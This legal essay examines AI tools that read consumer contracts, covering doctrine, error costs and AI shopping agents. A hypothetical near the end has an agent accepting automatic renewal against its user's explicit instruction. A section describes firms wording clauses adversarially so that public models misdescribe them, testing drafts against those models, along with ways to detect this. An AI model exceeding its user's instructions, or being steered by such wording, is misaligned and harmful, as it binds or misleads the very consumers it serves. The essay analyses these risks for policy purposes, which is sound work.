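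Gal and Zac suggest that an assistant could make discrimination harder by dealing with the seller on the buyer's behalf and hiding the buyer's details. *Private Again* (2026) goes further and argues that purchases through AI agents would deprive firms of the personal data that much modern discrimination depends on. But a seller that recognises an agent knows that the customer has help, which is all the firm in the example needs to know. Anonymity would protect non-users only if sellers found it hard to distinguish them from users.

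A firm can also give everyone the same harsh contract and waive it for customers who fight. Hoffman's example is US health insurance. Among patients on Affordable Care Act plans whose insurers denied in-network claims in 2023, fewer than 1% appealed, although most who did won. Hoffman shares the law professor Jennifer Oliva's concern that AI will help insurers predict who won't appeal.

According to the GitHub summary, Arbel and Becher suggest considering the law on unfair and deceptive practices as a tool against firms that discriminate between consumers based on whether they use smart readers. This seems most promising where a firm issues two different contracts, because a regulator can compare them. Selective leniency would be much harder to prove.

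### Contracts written to mislead the model

A firm could also keep its harsh term but reword it so that the software describes it more favorably. This would be an adversarial attack, in which a text is worded so that a machine-learning model misjudges it. Models learn statistical associations between wording and meaning, so a firm might find a phrasing that has the same legal effect but gets a milder summary or a better score. It could test drafts on the same public model its customers use. Automatic detectors of unfair clauses have already proved vulnerable to small changes in wording.

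Accidental errors can affect any clause, but a firm would aim an attack at the terms most likely to drive buyers away. If 60 buyers would leave over the harsh term, misleading just 13 of them would be enough to make the term profitable again.

According to the GitHub summary, Arbel and Becher want policymakers to develop ways to detect such attacks. Gal and Zac add that AI developers have their own incentives to limit manipulation. One simple check would be to run a contract through several models and have a person review any clause they describe very differently, although wording that causes an error in one model may cause it in others too.

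Deterring firms from writing clauses that mislead models looks harder. Courts interpret ambiguous terms against the drafter, but that rule wouldn't help much, because a clause can mislead a model and still be clear to a judge. Deceptive-practices law might fit better, but the firm would reply that its contract was accurate and that another company's app misled the customer. A regulator would probably need evidence of intent, such as records of the drafts the firm tested.

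Hoffman guesses that firms will respond to AI-assisted customers by making their grounds for refusing a claim vaguer, with phrases like "in the landlord's reasonable judgment", and by tightening deadlines and paperwork requirements. Firms may not need to trick the model, because a smart reader could explain a vague clause correctly and the tenant would still not know when she would get her deposit back.

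## What should change in the law

Competition would improve at most some terms, so courts and legislators still have to decide which protections to keep once software can read the fine print. The Restatement of Consumer Contracts, a summary of US consumer contract law, is a good test case. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers, approved it in 2022 and published it in 2024. Courts don't have to follow it, but many have begun to cite it. According to the auto-generated summary on Arbel's GitHub site, Arbel and Becher treat the draft version as an example of consumer protection based on the assumption that people don't read their contracts.

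### Which protections depend on non-reading?

Bar-Gill, Ben-Shahar and Marotta-Wurgler explain in *A Companion Guide to the Restatement of Consumer Contracts* why they drafted the Restatement's rules as they did. Several rules are based on the fact that consumers don't read contracts, but not all of them favour consumers. One concerns unconscionability, the doctrine under which courts refuse to enforce abusive terms. The procedural part of the doctrine requires a flaw in how the parties made the deal, such as unfair surprise.

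| Rule in the Restatement | The drafters' reason | What smart readers would change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sellers may supply terms after the purchase, if they announce them and let the buyer withdraw | Almost nobody reviews terms beforehand, so the delay does little harm | The delay would stop buyers from checking terms before they pay |
| Courts presume that standard terms are procedurally unconscionable | Most of these terms don't affect the decision to buy | The presumption would weaken for terms that begin to affect decisions |
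| Sellers can't use fine print to take back a promise made in an advertisement | Buyers rely on the promise and don't read the fine print | Some buyers would spot the contradiction, but the seller would still mislead the rest |

The rule that lets firms deliver terms after the sale favours firms. A smart reader can't check terms before purchase if they arrive inside the box, so the delay does more harm as the tools improve. Here the spread of smart readers would be a reason to give consumers more protection than they have now.

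The presumption about unconscionability depends on what buyers do. Bar-Gill and colleagues contrast a gym's termination fee, which customers weigh against a lower monthly price, with an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator and which hardly anyone considers when signing up. Competition can therefore limit the fee, but it has no such effect on the clause. A free app on every phone wouldn't change that until a substantial number of buyers let the clause affect their choice. A court would also have to decide what share counts as substantial, since in the earlier example losing fewer than one buyer in twenty made the harsh term unprofitable.

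Other reasons for intervention have little to do with reading. Bar-Gill and colleagues mention rash purchases, needlessly complicated transactions and designs that make it hard to refuse. Boyack, in *The Shape of Consumer Contracts*, cites scholars who doubt that knowing the terms helps consumers much, since consumers cannot change them. In *The Regulatory Review*, Arbel and Becher list outright bans on the worst terms among existing proposals. Such bans avoid this difficulty because they work whether or not anyone reads the contract.

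### A technical problem or a moral one?

In her Jotwell review, Elvy reads the article as suggesting that non-reading may be a technological problem that smart readers can help to solve, rather than an ethical one that deserves legal intervention. Blasie (2024), in *The Duty to Make Contracts Understandable*, takes nearly the opposite view. He imagines a world where all terms are fair and consumers read all of them but understand none. He argues that this should still be unacceptable under contract law, because people can't agree to a contract without an opportunity to understand it, even if they never use that opportunity.

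Blasie wants a uniform statute that would require sellers to make their standard contracts understandable to the average intended consumer. US legislatures and regulators have already passed more than 500 plain-language laws, but he considers most of them toothless.

Blasie has the better argument about who should make contracts understandable. He puts the duty on sellers, who choose the wording, so a free smart reader would not meet his demand, even though it gives everyone the opportunity to understand the terms. He recounts that when AT&T added an arbitration clause to its contract, it tested the envelope, the cover letter and the contract to make sure customers would not read the clause. If the law excused such conduct because customers could use an app, firms would have even less reason to write clearly.

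People can also misunderstand contracts they do read. In *Read But Not Understood?*, Schwarcz, Cude and colleagues surveyed about 2,500 US homeowners on whether a typical home insurance policy would cover seven losses, and showed the relevant policy text to only some of them. The text improved accuracy in three cases, made no significant difference in a fourth, and lowered accuracy by roughly 18 to 33 percentage points in the other three. The researchers suspect that people read a broad promise of cover and missed the exclusion further down. Software may be good at catching such exclusions. When the researchers checked their own answers with several AI systems, OpenAI's o3 found issues they had missed in one scenario.

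### "You could have asked your phone"

Schwarcz and colleagues think it is at least coherent to hold people to terms they chose not to read, but arguably illogical to hold them to terms they could not have understood. Smart readers weaken that objection by making contracts easier to understand, so they also weaken the basis for one of Becher's own proposals. As a Jotwell reviewer notes, he and Benoliel had urged judges to relax the duty to read when contracts are unreadable.

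Courts already expect people who can't read a contract to find help. Blasie cites a 2008 Pennsylvania case in which a man at a junkyard signed a release he couldn't read. The court held that he could have asked a bilingual acquaintance to translate or asked for a Spanish-speaking employee. The law firm Severson & Werson describes a similar ruling against Caballero, who signed an arbitration agreement in English when his mother entered a care facility. He couldn't read English, but the court held that he was responsible for having the agreement read or explained to him, unless someone had tricked him into signing. A judge who accepts this reasoning could easily expect people to use a phone that translates and explains contracts for free.

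Arbel and Becher want policymakers to resist expanding the duty to read too early, according to Arbel's GitHub summary. No court appears to have expanded it in the way they feared. Barnes points out in *Form Contract Consent and the Doctrinal Ordinariness of Limited Awareness* that courts have upheld the duty through more than a century of academic criticism. Courts would therefore need AI as a reason only for rejecting exceptions, not for binding people who never read.

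Recent cases have depended on whether the customer had fair notice that terms existed. In *Rose v. SpaceXAI*, a California federal court refused in October 2026 to send a customer of the Grok chatbot to arbitration (Goldman 2026, *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases*). The notice of the terms was at the very bottom of the screen, below the sign-up buttons. Grok could presumably have explained the terms, but the ruling depended on whether Rose would have seen the notice. The same month, a New York court held a user to X's terms because the link was near the sign-up button and he had later clicked "Got It" on a notice of changes.

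Appeals courts use the same approach. The Ninth Circuit refused to send a data-breach suit against LendingTree to arbitration because of how the company's websites presented the terms, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Says Lending Co. Can't Arbitrate In Snowflake MDL*. Customers who get clear notice still lose. Proskauer reports that in February 2026 an Indiana court held a cryptocurrency scam victim to terms they had accepted at a Bitcoin kiosk.

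This focus on notice protects consumers from the argument that they could have used their phones to understand the terms, because nobody can ask an app to explain terms she doesn't know about. That protection may not last. Bar-Gill and colleagues think judges turned to notice after the Supreme Court limited their power to strike down arbitration clauses as unconscionable, and they expect firms to learn quickly how to give the notice courts want. More disputes might then depend on whether customers could have understood the terms.

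### Three buyers

Suppose Ruth, Omar and Joan each buy a $400 phone from the same website. The site prominently links to its terms, which require customers to report faults within 14 days, and no statute overrides the deadline. Ruth doesn't use AI. Omar has a free chatbot but didn't ask it about the terms. Joan pasted the terms into her chatbot, which answered that she had a year. All three phones fail in the third week.

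Under the ordinary duty to read, all three are probably too late. A stricter duty would make it harder for them to argue for an exception.

That would be unfair to Ruth, who would lose the argument that the terms were too hard to read even though they had become no easier for her. Many adults still don't use chatbots, so a general assumption that buyers could have asked one would often be false. Judges could check whether each buyer had a chatbot on her phone, but this would cost more than most consumer claims are worth and would penalise people for having one.

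Omar's case is the best argument for a stricter duty, because asking would have taken him a minute, and on Ben-Shahar's view people should take such easy precautions. But he would have to ask about every purchase, and he would need to know that deadlines were worth asking about or have a tool that raised them unprompted. The deadline also played no part in his decision to buy. Under the Restatement's test, a court could still presume that the deadline was procedurally unconscionable, and then decide whether it was harsh enough to strike down.

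Joan did what the duty requires. She may be worse off than Omar if she noticed a fault in the first week and waited because she thought she had a year. A stricter duty would not take her effort into account. Only Omar's case supports a stricter duty, and the existing rule already binds him, so courts would gain little by adopting one.

### Who pays for Joan's mistake?

Joan's $400 loss is an error cost, a loss that results when a smart reader misstates a contract. Suppose 10,000 buyers ask about the deadline and 2% get a wrong answer, which was GPT-4o's error rate on Kolt's questions. If one phone in twenty fails after the deadline but within the year, ten of the 200 misinformed buyers lose $400 each. A company could easily absorb the $4,000 total by spreading it over all its users at 40 cents each, but the full $400 is a large loss for an individual buyer.

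The tool's maker is best placed to spread the cost, but its own terms are an obstacle. According to the GitHub summary, Arbel and Becher thought recourse for such errors was limited in 2022. In *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues examined the terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT as they stood in November 2025. None gave any assurance of accuracy, and all disclaimed warranties, for paying and free users alike. All six also made users liable for outputs, particularly when a third party complains. The disclaimers might defeat Joan's own claim, though the user-liability clauses wouldn't.

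Courts may not enforce the disclaimers in full. Most apply only as far as the law permits, and Pandit and colleagues argue that several of the providers' terms may be unfair under EU consumer law. Joan's claim over the contract she misunderstood would therefore depend on the provider's terms, which she probably didn't read.

A claim against the seller is less likely to succeed, because the seller's terms were accurate and it had no control over Joan's chatbot. But if the wrong answer came from the seller's own shopping assistant, a court could treat that answer as a promise by the seller. Under the Restatement, a seller's promises bind it even when the fine print contradicts them.

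Legislators could build on this by requiring large sellers to publish a short summary of their terms and to honour it wherever it is more generous than the full text. Sellers would then bear the cost of errors they are well placed to catch, and buyers would get something close to Blasie's understandable contract. But cautious lawyers might add qualifications until the summary was as long as the contract.

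### Accurate summaries of terms that don't bind

A smart reader can do harm even when it reads the contract correctly. Arbel's GitHub summary lists the risk of overcompliance, where the tool presents an unenforceable term as binding and the user obeys it. Suppose a gym's contract bars members from suing over injuries, in a state where courts won't enforce such a clause. A member injured by a machine might call a lawyer if she had never read the contract, but conclude that she had no claim if she had read an accurate summary of it.

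GPT-4's summary made this mistake more likely by omitting Netflix's reference to the applicable law. But even an accurate summary of the gym's contract could not prevent it, because nothing in the contract shows that the clause is void. The tool would also need information about where the user lives and what courts there enforce.

Overcompliance could also limit one of the main benefits Arbel and Becher hope for. They write in their abstract that smart readers can close some gaps in access to justice. Smart readers are most likely to do so after a firm has rejected a claim. Schwarcz and colleagues note that understandable policies help consumers, agents and lawyers detect and challenge wrongful denials by insurers. A tool that reads only the policy could find a promise of cover that the insurer ignored, but it could not identify an exclusion as invalid, and it might lead the user to give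 up.

### Courts and agencies as readers

Judges have started to consult language models about what texts mean. Hoffman's *Consumers' Unreasonable Textual Expectations* cites *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, a 2024 appeal in which a judge used one to help interpret a contract. Hoffman and Arbel propose that a judge first study the wording, then ask a model for other plausible readings and how likely ordinary readers are to hold each one. Under the Restatement, courts resolve ambiguous terms according to the consumer's reasonable expectations. If several models misread the 14-day deadline in the same way, Joan would have some evidence that the wording was ambiguous, though a misreading by only one would be weak evidence.

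Models might also help courts fill gaps where a contract doesn't cover the dispute. Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked people to predict it. Laypeople were right about half the time, twice the rate of chance, and lawyers did only slightly better. Language models did far better on a task of this kind in *Generative Gap Filling*. The method has a drawback for consumers, because firms write consumer contracts and a model that predicts the usual term will tend to predict the one firms prefer. *Contractual Deepfakes* (2026) lists several critiques of the wider idea of letting models interpret contracts, including Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein's *Generative Misinterpretation*.

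The case for agencies using smart readers is stronger. Suppose 200 of 10,000 contracts contain a banned clause, and the software catches 180 of them but wrongly flags another 490. The agency's staff would read 670 contracts instead of 10,000 and find 90% of the violations. They would discard the false alarms before anyone was harmed, whereas Joan had nobody to check her answer. This would also help people like Ruth who never use a smart reader.

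### When software accepts the terms

AI agents that shop for their users make it harder to tell who agreed to what. According to Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent*, the user may accept the terms when she sets up the agent, perhaps weeks before the purchase, or only when the agent clicks. *Artificial acceptance* (2026), by the UK law firm Cripps, notes that the agent may not ask for her explicit consent. Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* says it is unsettled who bears losses, including those that arise when an agent accepts the wrong terms.

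European law treats an agent as a means of expressing its user's will, according to Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says I Agree, Who's Consenting?*. The agent's acceptance binds the user only if she gave it the authority to accept or it appeared to have that authority. Suppose Joan tells her agent never to accept automatic renewal, and it accepts anyway. She has a good argument that she isn't bound, but the seller never saw her instruction and will reply that the agent appeared to have the authority to accept.

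US courts have so far ruled on a related issue under anti-hacking law. In March 2026 a district court barred Perplexity's shopping assistant from helping people shop on Amazon, and in August the Ninth Circuit vacated the order. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, explains that the appeals court considered the user, rather than Perplexity, to be the one who accessed Amazon's computers. The court did not decide whether an agent can accept terms, but if courts applied the same reasoning to contract law, the agent's click would count as the user's own. Ballard Spahr (2026) reads the ruling as leaving retailers free to enforce their website terms through contract and tort claims.

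The result can be different when the stand-in is human. Law360's *Uber Text Doesn't Bind Guest Rider To Arbitrate, DC Circ. Says* reports the case of a man severely injured in an Uber his wife ordered. The court held that Uber could not force him into arbitration because he had never created an account or agreed to its terms. A person who uses an AI agent has at least told it to shop for her, so this precedent would help her mainly where the agent exceeded her instructions.

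Agents would also unsettle the rules on notice. SpaceXAI lost to Rose because a person signing up could easily miss a notice at the edge of the screen, but software that processes the page's text would not miss it. If a court treated a user as having seen everything her agent processed, it could find that she had notice of every term, including those the agent never showed her. She would then be in much the position that Arbel and Becher warned about, even if no court had announced a stricter duty to read. Courts could avoid this by counting only the terms the agent showed her. Sellers would object that they can't see what the agent showed, so they would need a way to make it confirm, before paying, that the user had seen the main terms.
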